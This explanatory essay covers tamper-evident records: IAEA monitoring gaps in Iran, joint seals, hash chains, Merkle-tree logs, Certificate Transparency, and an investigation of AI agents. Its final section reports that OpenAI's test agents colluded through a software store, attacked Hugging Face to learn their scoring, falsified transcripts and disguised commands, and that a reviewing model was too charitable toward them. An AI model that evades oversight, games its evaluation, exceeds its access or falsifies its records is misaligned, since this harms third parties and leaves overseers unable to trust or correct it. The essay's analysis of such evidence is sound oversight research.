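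A blast that destroys a camera may well destroy its memory too. It is stranger that the inspectors saw no remnant of either part, since the storage medium of the badly damaged camera survived. But Iran had held the remains for ten weeks by the time the inspectors saw them in September, so they could learn very little about what had been on the workshop floor in June.

Iran had an obvious motive for removing the recording if the workshop had been making parts it wanted to hide. *UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site* (Gambrell, 2021) reports that Iran claimed, without offering evidence, that the IAEA's cameras had helped the attackers plan the operation, and that the IAEA denied it. Officials who believed this would have had another motive, which was to take the recording unit apart themselves. The missing recording is good reason to suspect interference, but weak evidence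 about what the workshop was making.

An encrypted copy stored in Vienna, with the key held in Tehran, would have survived the explosion. Iran could still have refused to release the key, and it might not have trusted the encryption, but the two sides would not have argued over a missing memory unit.

In December Iran agreed to let the agency install new cameras but continued to withhold the footage. *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) dates the gap in the agency's knowledge of centrifuge production at Karaj from June 2021 to January 2022.

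### What the agency can no longer reconstruct

On 8 June 2022, Iran asked the IAEA to remove all the equipment that went beyond its basic treaty obligations. Over the next three days, inspectors took out 27 cameras and two instruments that monitored uranium enrichment and heavy water (IAEA, 2022). They left the equipment at the sites under IAEA seals, and at three of the centrifuge sites they stored the recordings the same way (IAEA, 2022). IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi warned that Iran could now make centrifuges and move them to unknown places: "When we lose this, then it's anybody's guess" (Los Angeles Times, *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says*, 2022).

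That September, Grossi told the Board that to fill the gap, the agency would have to establish whether the recordings from February 2021 to June 2022 were complete and accurate, and Iran would have to provide comprehensive records of its own (IAEA, 2022). Even then, he expected considerable difficulty in confirming Iran's declared stock of centrifuges. The footage could expose false records by contradicting them, but for the period without footage, a workshop's own records cannot show that it made nothing beyond what they list. Zhao's proof identifies the same problem in the logs of AI agents.

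The deal never came back into force. By September 2025, the IAEA no longer referred to recovering its continuity of knowledge. It reported in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that it had lost this continuity for the production and stock of centrifuges and two of their main components, as well as heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and would not be able to restore it.

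Gaps in monitoring are particularly hard to repair for centrifuges. Inspectors who lose track of a cask of uranium can find it and measure what is in it now. If they lose track of a centrifuge workshop, they can count the machines Iran shows them, but they cannot tell how many others it made. They would have needed an unbroken record of the workshop's output, and they cannot recreate the missing months afterward.

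The agency then lost track of the uranium as well. Israel, later joined by the United States, attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. At the time of the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published in June 2026, after a second round of attacks began that February. The agency could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, and could give no figure for centrifuges.

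The agency's report of 13 November 2026 showed no improvement. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* says that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility. The Board had referred Iran to the Security Council that month. The agency wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared nuclear material, but it did not accuse Iran of diverting any. Some of the seals on the uranium may be intact, but as Johnston and Warner point out, a seal gives no information until somebody inspects it.

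Iran justifies keeping inspectors out by accusing the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. When Washington offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran said the money might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi promised to protect confidential information. Whatever Iran's motives, a host that expects an attack has good reason to worry about what an inspector's camera might reveal.

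### When neither side trusts the instrument

Disarmament inspectors face this worry in a more extreme form. In the UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, a country with nuclear weapons and one without studied how outsiders could verify the dismantling of a warhead. They swapped roles in a 2009 exercise, with Norwegians playing the weapon state and the British playing the inspectors. A radioactive source stood in for the warhead.

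The inspectors in such an exercise want to confirm that a closed container holds what the host has declared. A detector can measure the gamma rays from the container, but the full reading from a real warhead would reveal design secrets. The two countries therefore developed an information barrier, a system of hardware and software that compares the reading with agreed criteria and shows only a red or green light.

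The host must be sure that the instrument reveals nothing beyond the colour of its light, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not altered it to show green for an empty box. Either side could settle its own doubts by taking the instrument away for a week to examine it, but the other side would then have no reason to trust it. Once the instrument has measured a real warhead, the host cannot let the inspector take it home, because it may still contain a trace of the reading.

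Iran and the IAEA had a milder version of this problem at Karaj. Before the new cameras were installed, the IAEA agreed to give Iranian security and judicial officials a sample camera to analyse in the presence of its inspectors (IAEA 2021). According to Iran International, Grossi said that other countries also routinely check cameras before installation. The supervised analysis let Iran look for a hidden transmitter and let the inspectors see that nobody added anything to the camera.

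The two sides cannot stay in the room together forever, so they need to seal the container jointly. Each side applies its own seal, and neither can open the container alone without breaking the other's seal. Iran's camera recordings were protected this way from September 2021. As long as both seals were sound, the inspectors could not secretly watch the footage and Iran could not secretly edit it.

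The two seals don't protect both sides equally, though, because the container stays on the host's premises. The host can practise on the inspector's seal for months, while the inspector sees the host's seal only during visits. The host may even fit both seals. Johnston and colleagues note that inspectors often have to watch while the facility's staff do the work, which gives the staff a chance to leave a seal partly open or substitute another one. Workload is another reason to let the host's staff handle seals. Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel will need seals on its transport casks about once a day for decades, which would overburden the inspectors. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) therefore considers how the operators could handle the seals.

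### Choosing devices at random

Johnston and colleagues list "choose or keep" among the remedies for this kind of trickery. In a typical arrangement, the host supplies a batch of identical devices, and the inspector picks at random which to use and which to keep for examination. The inspector can take the kept devices home and dismantle them, since they have never been near a warhead. The host has to prepare the whole batch before it knows which devices the inspector will examine.

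Suppose the host has altered two of the 20 devices it supplies, and the inspector examines five at random. Of the C(20,5) = 15,504 possible selections, C(18,5) = 8,568 include neither altered device, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − C(18,5)/C(20,5), or about 45 per cent. If the inspector examines ten devices, the chance rises to about 76 per cent. To get above 95 per cent, the inspector would have to examine 16.

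If the host alters two of 20 devices and the inspector examines five, the chance of detection is 45 per cent. But the host also needs an altered device to end up in use. If the inspector picks one of the other 15 for the real measurement, the host gets an altered device into use undetected only about 7 per cent of the time. Altering more devices makes it likelier that one goes into use, but also that the inspector finds one. The host does best by altering three, which gives it about an 8 per cent chance of success and a 60 per cent chance of exposure. Most governments would presumably find those odds unattractive. The host's odds are much better if all 15 remaining devices go into use, as they might with cameras or seals. Then one altered device may be enough, and a host that alters two succeeds 55 per cent of the time.

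All these figures assume that an inspector who examines an altered device always recognises the alteration. If the inspector recognises it only half the time, the 45 per cent chance falls to 24 per cent and the 76 per cent chance to 44 per cent. If the inspector recognises it one time in ten, examining ten devices gives about a 10 per cent chance of detection. An inspector who cannot recognise the alteration will find nothing even after examining all 20 devices. Comparing the devices with one another also fails if the fault is in the shared design, because every device then has it.

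The draw must also be unpredictable, and the host must not be able to swap devices afterwards, so random selection should be combined with joint sealing. Random selection can protect the host too. Iran would have learned more about the Karaj cameras by examining one it had drawn at random from the batch awaiting installation than by examining a sample the IAEA had picked.

Either side can first give its examiners blind samples to measure how often they recognise an altered device, as the team that studied the Sochi bottles did.

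## Public logs of web certificates

Most organisations under investigation hold their own digital records, as Iran did with the recordings from the IAEA's cameras and Russia did with the official version of the Moscow database. A fingerprint of those records held by an outsider can reveal later changes. The best-known logs built on this idea are public and list the certificates that identify websites.

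### Rewriting a private log

The simplest design is a hash chain. Suppose a developer logs a safety test in three entries. It hashes the first entry to get a fingerprint, then hashes the second entry together with the first fingerprint, and the third entry together with the second, so each fingerprint depends on every entry so far. The table shows what happens if the developer later rewrites the second entry. The fingerprints in the table are made up, and real ones are much longer.

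| Entry | What the developer hashes | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test starts | Entry 1 | 4f2 | 4f2 |
| 2. Model gives a dangerous answer (rewritten as a refusal) | Entry 2 and the first fingerprint | 9b7 | c13 |
| 3. Test ends | Entry 3 and the second fingerprint | 05e | e88 |

If the developer changed only the text of entry 2, anyone checking the chain would notice that the entry no longer produces 9b7. But a developer that controls the whole log can also replace 9b7 with c13 and 05e with e88. Every link in the new chain is then correct, and recomputing even a million entries takes seconds.

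The rewrite can be detected only if someone other than the developer kept 9b7 or 05e. An auditor who wrote down 05e on the evening of the test can recompute the chain later, get e88, and know that something has changed, though not what. With only the first fingerprint, 4f2, the auditor could not detect the rewrite, because 4f2 covers only the first entry. With 9b7, the auditor could detect the rewrite but not the removal of the third entry, because the first two entries would still match 9b7. The auditor needs to record new fingerprints regularly because the developer can rewrite anything added since the last recorded one without being detected.

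Linked records of this kind go back to *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), which proposed a way to stop an inventor from backdating an idea, even with the help of the company that stamped the document. The inventor sends the document's hash to the company, which returns a signed, numbered certificate containing the time, the hash and linking information from the previous client's certificate. The company also tells the inventor who made the next request. A sceptic can then ask that next client for their certificate, check that it contains the inventor's hash, and repeat the check with each later client.

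To backdate a document, the company would have to insert its hash into certificates that other people already hold. The only remaining way to cheat that Haber and Stornetta found is to prepare a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. The scheme also depends on at least some clients keeping their certificates. It cannot prove that a document was new, because the author may have written it years before the company stamped it.

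A company called Surety has used these ideas since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes 2018 photographs of Haber with the then-current hash circled in the New York Times. To rewrite its records undetected, Surety would also have to alter the copies of the newspaper that libraries and readers have kept.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a design for logs whose operator nobody trusts. The operator writes and signs the log, clients submit events, and auditors demand proof that the old entries are unchanged. At least one auditor must be incorruptible. Clients pass each signed fingerprint to the auditors immediately, so that a client cannot later conspire with the operator to change an old entry. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop the operator from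 destroying records, and do not try to.

Their main advance was to reduce the data needed to check an entry. Proving that a randomly chosen event belongs to a hash chain of 80 million events might take 800 megabytes, while their method needed three kilobytes. Easy checks matter because an operator who knows that nobody will check an entry can change it without being caught.

### DigiNotar's missing records

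When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. A certification authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site's name. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities, and in general any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any site. An impostor can therefore use a certificate from an authority the bank has never dealt with.

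In June 2011 an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority, and on 10 July issued the first false certificate. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) reports that DigiNotar found 128 false certificates during a routine check on 19 July. By the end of the month it had revoked 333 and believed it had contained the intrusion. *Operation Black Tulip*, by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticises the company for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities.

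DigiNotar had missed at least one certificate, which covered Google's sites. From early August, somebody used it to intercept the connections of Google users, almost all of them in Iran. In late August, an Iranian user wrote on a Google forum that Chrome had warned of a problem with the certificate, which is the first known public mention of it. Google had built a list of the keys its own sites used into Chrome. Cloudflare, which provides internet infrastructure to many websites, says this technique does not scale well to the whole web.

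The serial number of the Google certificate was missing from DigiNotar's records. *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), explains that DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder had taken over, and that Fox-IT found signs of tampering. A suspicious log entry was still some evidence of what had happened, but investigators could not conclude from a lack of such entries that the intruder had done nothing. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and could not say whether there were more.

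The investigators did have one outside source of information. Browsers often query an authority by serial number to check whether it has revoked a certificate, so a query about a number missing from DigiNotar's records might come from a victim of an unknown certificate. Queries about the Google certificate came from 298,140 internet addresses. By default, DigiNotar's server returned "good" for serial numbers it did not recognise, so on 1 September its staff changed that response to "revoked".

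This and similar attacks led a team at Google to develop Certificate Transparency in 2013. Certification authorities submit their certificates to public logs run by several organisations. FreeIPA's *Using Certificate Transparency logs* describes the usual order of events. The authority first sends a log a precertificate, which commits the authority to signing an almost identical certificate. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is in effect a promise to include the entry. The authority then puts this timestamp in the final certificate.

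Many browsers reject a certificate unless it has timestamps from at least two logs, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Someone who broke into an authority today could still sign a false certificate for Google. But to use it against these browsers, the intruder would first have to submit it to logs that Google can search.

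### Two proofs from eight entries

In a hash chain, checking one old entry can require processing all the later ones. Certificate Transparency logs instead use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the operator hashes each entry to get h1 to h8, then hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, h3 and h4 together to get h34, and so on until only one hash, called the root, remains.

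```
                    root
             /                \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
      h12     h34          h56     h78
      / \     / \          / \     / \
    h1   h2 h3   h4      h5   h6 h7   h8
```

The operator signs the root along with the number of entries. Changing any entry would change every hash above it, including the root.

Suppose the owner of a website has entry 3 and the signed root, and wants proof that the entry is in the log. The operator sends three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The owner then does four calculations.

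1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 with h5678, and compare the result with the signed root.

This is an inclusion proof. If entry 3 were not in the log, the operator would have to find other hashes that produced the same root, which is infeasible if the hash function is sound.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the end of the log since an earlier version. Suppose an auditor kept the root from when the log had six entries, which the operator made by hashing h1234 with h56. The log now has eight entries and a new root, and the operator sends the auditor h1234, h56 and h78.

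The auditor hashes h1234 with h56 and checks the result against the old root. The auditor then hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678, hashes h1234 with h5678, and checks the result against the new root. Both calculations use the same h1234 and h56, so the first six entries must be the same in both logs. If the operator had changed entry 2 in the meantime, h1234 would be different, and no three hashes would fit both roots. The auditor can do this without reading any entries, which helps if they contain confidential material such as test questions.

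Each time the log doubles in size, an inclusion proof needs one more hash. Twenty doublings turn one entry into 1,048,576, so a proof for a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. One of Cloudflare's certificate logs, Nimbus2024, has 962,089,707 entries, and a proof for any of them needs at most 30 hashes. Consistency proofs grow at about the same rate.

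### Split views and witnesses

These proofs compare entries with a root, so they rely on everyone having the same root. A dishonest operator could create a split view by keeping two versions of a log, one with a false certificate for Google and one without. It could show the first version to the people it wanted to deceive and the second to Google. The inclusion and consistency proofs for each version would all be valid.

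The operator could never merge the two versions, because no consistency proof connects them, so it would have to keep each group on its own version. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft standard for logs of users' encryption keys, calls such a split "permanent and easily detectable". The split is easy to detect if the two groups compare roots, but an internet user in Tehran and a Google engineer in California would not ordinarily do that.

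Surety dealt with this problem by publishing its hash in a newspaper, where every reader saw the same one. Crosby and Wallach suggested either publishing the fingerprints or having auditors exchange the ones they had received. Many newer logs use witnesses, outside parties that each record the last root they signed. Under the *tlog witness* specification, the log sends a witness its new root with a consistency proof from an earlier one. The witness checks the proof and returns its own signature, called a cosignature. The *tlog cosignature* specification describes how software that relies on the log can require cosignatures from a minimum number of witnesses, or quorum, before it trusts an inclusion proof.

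The size of the quorum determines how many witnesses a dishonest operator would need to corrupt. Suppose there are 15 witnesses and the software requires eight cosignatures. To get two conflicting versions of the log accepted, the operator needs 16 cosignatures, so at least one witness has to sign both versions. An honest witness would refuse, but one corrupt witness could be enough. If the software requires 12 cosignatures, the operator needs 24 and has to corrupt at least nine witnesses. The larger quorum is less reliable, however, because the software cannot accept a new root if four witnesses are offline.

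The people who might be deceived must also trust some of the same witnesses as the people searching the log for false entries. If one group trusts five witnesses and the other trusts five different ones, the operator can show each set of witnesses a different version of the log, and all ten can honestly sign what they see.

Haber and Stornetta proposed a different safeguard in 1991, in which a document's hash determines who must sign its timestamp. A forger cannot choose the signers, and has to keep altering the document until its hash selects only people willing to lie. If half of all possible signers are corrupt and the scheme requires 50 signatures, this takes about 2^50, or a million billion, attempts on average. Even if 90 per cent are corrupt, requiring about 330 signatures makes forgery equally hard. The scheme uses chance much as an inspector does when picking devices at random from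 a batch.

#### Witnesses in use

The working witness networks mainly protect logs of software. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)* describes two of them. The first, OmniWitness, monitored six logs, including logs of Go programming language packages and Android software. Its developers had trouble managing updates to its software and to the list of logs each witness should check.

Its successor, ArmoredWitness, is a small device with open-source hardware and software that a custodian can plug in at home or at work. Trusted custodians hold 15 of these devices. Spreading them out makes it harder to coerce a single team, and a public log records every version of the devices' firmware. But one team, TrustFabric, is behind the whole network, and transparency.dev acknowledges that more independent organisations would make the network stronger. Counting the devices as 15 separate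 witnesses overstates their independence, because a flaw in the shared design could affect all of them at once.

Browsers that enforce Certificate Transparency have weaker protection than users of newer logs. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who works on these logs, notes that users of newer logs check an inclusion proof, whereas Certificate Transparency relies on signed timestamps. If an operator issued a timestamp and then broke its promise to log the certificate, the browser would not detect this. Newer logs also protect better against split views.

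Requiring timestamps from two logs reduces this risk, though an authority may run one of them itself. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, 2026) lists the logs that some big certification authorities were using in April 2026. DigiCert used Google's logs and its own, and Sectigo used one of Google's and one of its own. To hide a false certificate from everyone except its victims, either authority would also have needed Google to break the promise made in its log's timestamp.

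Public logs do not suit records that have to stay private. *Checkpointed Local Log* (Mih, 2026), an individual proposal for an internet standard, describes a system in which the operator keeps its own log and regularly sends an outside witness a signed statement of the log's size and current state. The witness checks that each statement is consistent with the earlier ones and keeps or countersigns it. An auditor could use this system to check that a developer had not altered its earlier records, without making the test questions public. Unlike the whistleblower's copy of the Moscow database, though, the statements could not be used to restore what the developer deleted.

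### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

These safeguards do not ensure that entries are true. Crosby and Wallach concede that a malicious client could insert garbage, and witnesses do not check the content of entries. A log with perfect proofs will therefore preserve false entries along with true ones. In Certificate Transparency this is intentional, because victims can find false certificates only if the log includes them.

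From February 2024 to August 2025, the Croatian certification authority Fina issued twelve certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission. The address belongs to a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up the addresses of websites. Someone who had one of these certificates and its private key, and who could intercept the traffic, could have impersonated the service and read or altered lookups from devices that trusted Fina. Windows trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox and Apple's and Google's mobile systems did not.

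The certificates were conspicuous because they named a fictional company, TEST D.D., and most of the website names on them had never been registered. Even so, the first known public mention of the problem came only on 1 September 2025, in a post on the forum Hacker News. The table gives the dates for the first certificate and for the three that Fina had not revoked by then.

| Certificate | Valid from | Revoked | Days from start of validity to first public mention |
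|---|---|---|---|
| First issued | 18 February 2024 | 33 minutes later | 561 |
| Still valid when found | 24 May 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 100 |
| Still valid when found | 18 July 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 45 |
| Still valid when found | 26 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 6 |

These dates are when each certificate became valid. The logs may have received some of them a little later, but the difference is probably small because an authority normally submits a precertificate before it signs the final certificate. Evidence of the problem was therefore in public logs for about a year and a half. The oldest certificate that someone could still have used had been there for just over three months, which is the better measure of the danger. Fina revoked four of the other eight certificates within minutes and the remaining four within six weeks.

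Fina revoked three of the certificates within five minutes on 6 November 2024. Someone at Fina was evidently clearing up test certificates ten months before the public report, but Fina issued another for the same address in March 2025.

Cloudflare was well placed to notice the certificates because it runs its own certificate logs and a service that alerts customers to certificates issued for their sites. The company says it failed in three ways. Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. It had not set up enough filtering to pick out suspicious certificates among the huge number issued for its names. It also had not switched on alerts for all its domains, because they were so noisy. Two people then reported the certificates through its programme for security flaws, on 2 and 3 September, and staff misjudged both reports.

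Cloudflare finally acted on a message to a public mailing list. In *Incident Report*, Zhang (2025) gave the serial numbers of the three valid certificates and links to the log entries, so anyone could check the complaint without trusting Zhang. Within an hour and a half of seeing the message, the company had an initial list of nine certificates. Microsoft began blocking them that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

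Other readers of the list then searched the logs for more mistakes by Fina. They found a certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and others with private network addresses or with spaces in website names. DigiNotar's investigators could never establish how many false certificates existed, but outsiders could quickly start counting Fina's faulty certificates because the evidence was outside Fina's control.

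#### Certificates that never reached a log

The count covers only certificates that someone submitted to a log. Browsers make authorities log certificates by rejecting unlogged ones, but most programs that use the 1.1.1.1 service do not check whether a certificate was logged. Fina could have kept its test certificates out of the logs, and those programs would still have accepted them on any device that trusted Fina. Cloudflare therefore calls the detection "a lucky one". Cloudflare also searched the logs for other unauthorised certificates and found none, but that search could not have found certificates that were never logged.

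*Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates* (Perincic) gives Fina's own account, which is that staff made the certificates for internal tests, entered the addresses by mistake, and later destroyed the private keys. This is plausible, given the made-up company and how quickly Fina revoked several of the certificates. But Cloudflare says it cannot verify what happened to the keys. It found no evidence of misuse, though it probably would not have seen an attacker placed between a user and the service. The logs contain only certificates, so they don't show what anyone did with the keys.

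A reader asked whether Fina logged all its website certificates. Perincic replied that it did not log one type, used under the EU's payment services rules, and that 33 of these were valid at the time. Nothing suggests that they are faulty, but outsiders cannot search them for mistakes as they did with the logged certificates. Without Fina's answer, outsiders might not have known how many there were.

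#### Who reads the log

Fina's internal checks also missed the test certificates. Staff examined a sample of certificates issued to customers and, by an oversight, left out those Fina had issued to itself. Fina's written policy had allowed such certificates since 2019, and its annual internal and external audits evidently did not stop the practice. Croatia's regulator then asked for a new audit by a firm that had never audited Fina. That audit finished in early 2026.

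Reading every entry takes resources that most website owners lack, so they rely on monitoring companies. According to *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*, one of these companies, SSLMate, keeps a 51-terabyte database of the contents of every Certificate Transparency log. But in the case described there, somebody had to post a single odd certificate to a mailing list before SSLMate searched its database to see how widespread the problem was.

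A monitoring company can spot a certificate with a space in a website name, because no valid name has one. It usually cannot tell whether a well-formed certificate is unauthorised, since only the site's owner knows which certificates it requested. Outsiders caught Fina's certificates partly because 1.1.1.1 is so well known that an obscure test company was very unlikely to control it. If Fina had made the same mistake with a small business's address, probably only the business could have recognised the log entry as false.

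## Agent transcripts that OpenAI supplied to outside investigators

Anyone could look up Fina's faulty certificates because other organisations ran the logs. But when OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI itself held most of the evidence, and the agents had been trying to falsify some of it.

To test how well its models could exploit security flaws in software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, AI models that work through long tasks on their own. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through an internal software store. Roughly 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how OpenAI would score their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company noticed suspicious activity on 19 July,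 connected it to the attack the next day and disclosed it on 21 July.

OpenAI's scorer did not read the agents' transcripts, which record each agent's written reasoning, its commands and their results. But the agents expected it to, which gave them a reason to tamper with records that investigators would later need.

### The terms

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation and its findings. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises between late July and mid-August. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

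The team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance. Six resembled ones that METR had proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the data dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate, or the agents' break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

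The team could ask for data but could not retrieve it directly from OpenAI's infrastructure. It also could not run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms. It let the team publish verbatim 30 of the more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning in the team's private report, so the team paraphrased some of the others. The team could still state at the top of the published report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the text acknowledging it, and it said that OpenAI had not.

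These terms gave the team less than METR had asked for in late July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists METR's requests: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data. The team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and eventually got nearly complete transcripts.

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the investigators could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices. After their last visit, they added a few anecdotes that they could no longer check against the transcripts. In one case, they could not confirm that an agent had carried out a risky experiment it had apparently agreed to.

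### Looking for missing transcripts

OpenAI chose the first transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. It supplied about 80, then about 200 more when the team asked for a broader set. The team could test this selection because it also had OpenAI's copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Posting a message normally leaves a record in the agent's own transcript, so a complete set of transcripts should account for nearly every message.

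The team drew 100 messages at random and tried to identify who wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team identified the writers of only three of those. OpenAI searched harder and found the writers of six, then repeated the test on a larger sample. The table shows how the results changed after OpenAI supplied more transcripts.

| Who ran the test | Transcripts available | Messages tested | Result |
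|---|---|---|---|
| METR's team, early August | About 285 | 15 about the attack | Author found for 3 |
| OpenAI, repeating the test | About 285 | About 300 about the attack | Author found for 25% |
| METR's team, mid-August | About 1,300 | 100 on any subject | Author found for 99, exact action for 93 |

Three messages out of 15 is an imprecise result, compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 4 to 48 per cent. OpenAI's repeat was therefore useful. After allowing for missed matches, it put the share of activity in the first transcripts at roughly 30 per cent.

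On 3 August the team had asked for a fuller set, but offered to publish without it as long as the report described the gap. OpenAI initially chose to go ahead without it, saying a complete set would take much longer to assemble. After the sampling showed how large the gap was, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. It selected all runs of this test by either of the two models between 7 and 13 July whose transcripts mentioned the message board's address. Investigators can work out what a rule this simple excludes, such as agents that communicated only by other means.

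Wijk and colleagues concluded from the new sample that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. The sample only just supports this, because if 5 per cent of messages had come from missing agents, a sample of 100 would still include at most one of them about 4 per cent of the time. Many transcripts also had gaps, partly because resets of the agents' computers had wiped recent activity, so the team estimated that it had a little over 90 per cent of the activity itself.

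Sampling is much worse at finding a few missing transcripts. Suppose someone had withheld three transcripts whose agents together wrote one in every 400 messages. A sample of 100 messages would have only a 22 per cent chance of including any of theirs. Even if it did, investigators might blame a single untraced message on a reset.

The test also works only if the copy of the message board is complete, and that copy came from OpenAI too. If someone had removed both an agent's transcript and its messages, the sample could not have revealed it, although other agents' replies might have. Towards the end, the team compiled a second list of messages from the transcripts, which had about 110,000 entries, far more than the board. The team thinks some were duplicates and most of the rest were messages that agents tried and failed to post. That is plausible, but a message deleted from the board would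 also appear only on the second list. Checking whether any agent replied to the unmatched messages would help distinguish deleted messages from failed posts, because agents could not have read a message that never reached the board.

The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. The team estimated when each action took place from moments when an agent had looked up the time or received a dated reply from a website. It then chose 20 actions and asked OpenAI for the exact times, which matched the estimates to within a few minutes. Because the team chose the actions, OpenAI could not have picked convenient examples, but 20 is too few to find rare large errors. In its own tests, the team found one estimate that was off by about nine hours.

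The team had only OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted, though it saw no sign of redaction. It also had only OpenAI's attestation that the team was not missing any critical steps between 26 June, when agents first gained administrator access to the software store, and 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the store and cleared the earlier messages. The team saw only one transcript from before the replacement, yet OpenAI's own technical report describes agents running commands on the store and sharing credentials during those days. OpenAI made the judgement about whether any of this was critical to the later attack. The technical report adds that OpenAI preserved the old store's storage on 5 July, so the earlier messages may still exist.

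Hugging Face's records, which OpenAI did not control, provided a partial check. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found, and both companies' investigations found the same outside storage account. This is good evidence that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, but it reveals little about what they wrote to one another.

### What the agents could change

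At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained falsified records. Agents first found a way to insert invented text at the start of a command's results, and later found a way to make a transcript show one command while their computer ran another. Every case the team found was a small and obvious test. In one, a command should have printed one word and then paused, but it apparently printed a different word immediately.

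The true number is probably higher, because the team used an AI model to search for falsified records and the search missed at least one agent known to have made them. An earlier search for deception had not detected the falsification, and the team discovered it only on its third visit. If the investigation had ended after the two days OpenAI originally offered, the report would presumably not have mentioned it.

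Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler changes. They argue that agents able to hide their tampering completely would probably have made clumsier attempts first, and that the team would have expected to see some of those. The argument is reasonable because the agents developed their techniques by trial and error and had to set them up with commands that the transcripts recorded. But once an agent could swap commands, it could disguise whatever it did next, and the search had already missed some of the clumsy attempts.

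The team found no case of an agent rewriting earlier entries in its transcript. Agents did edit the logs on their own computers, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts through a separate mechanism. This probably protected the evidence better than sealing the local logs would have.

The message board was more exposed to tampering. Agents had administrator credentials for the software store by 13 July and controlled the computers it ran on by 19 July, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The team saw some failed attempts to delete messages and thinks the agents had little reason to try. However, it had no transcripts from the agents that broke into OpenAI's infrastructure in the following week, when tampering would have been easiest.

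Some of the agents had protected their own messages with cryptographic signatures. On 13 July, when the attack was nearly over, 19 agents published their keys, and by the end of the day they had signed about 430 messages. A valid signature shows that nobody without the key has altered the message, but it doesn't show whether anyone has deleted other messages.

After discovering the intrusion, OpenAI reinstalled the compromised machines and began rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage. This is normal practice after a break-in, but it destroys any traces that haven't already been copied.

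### An analyst from among the suspects

Many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. Three people could not read them in six days, so the team used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. This OpenAI model had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation.

The model was often too charitable to those agents. One agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked for a second review, another copy of the model suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk told the press that the model's main fault was being "very credulous". The model also made ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for a chart and inventing differences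 between two sets of transcripts.

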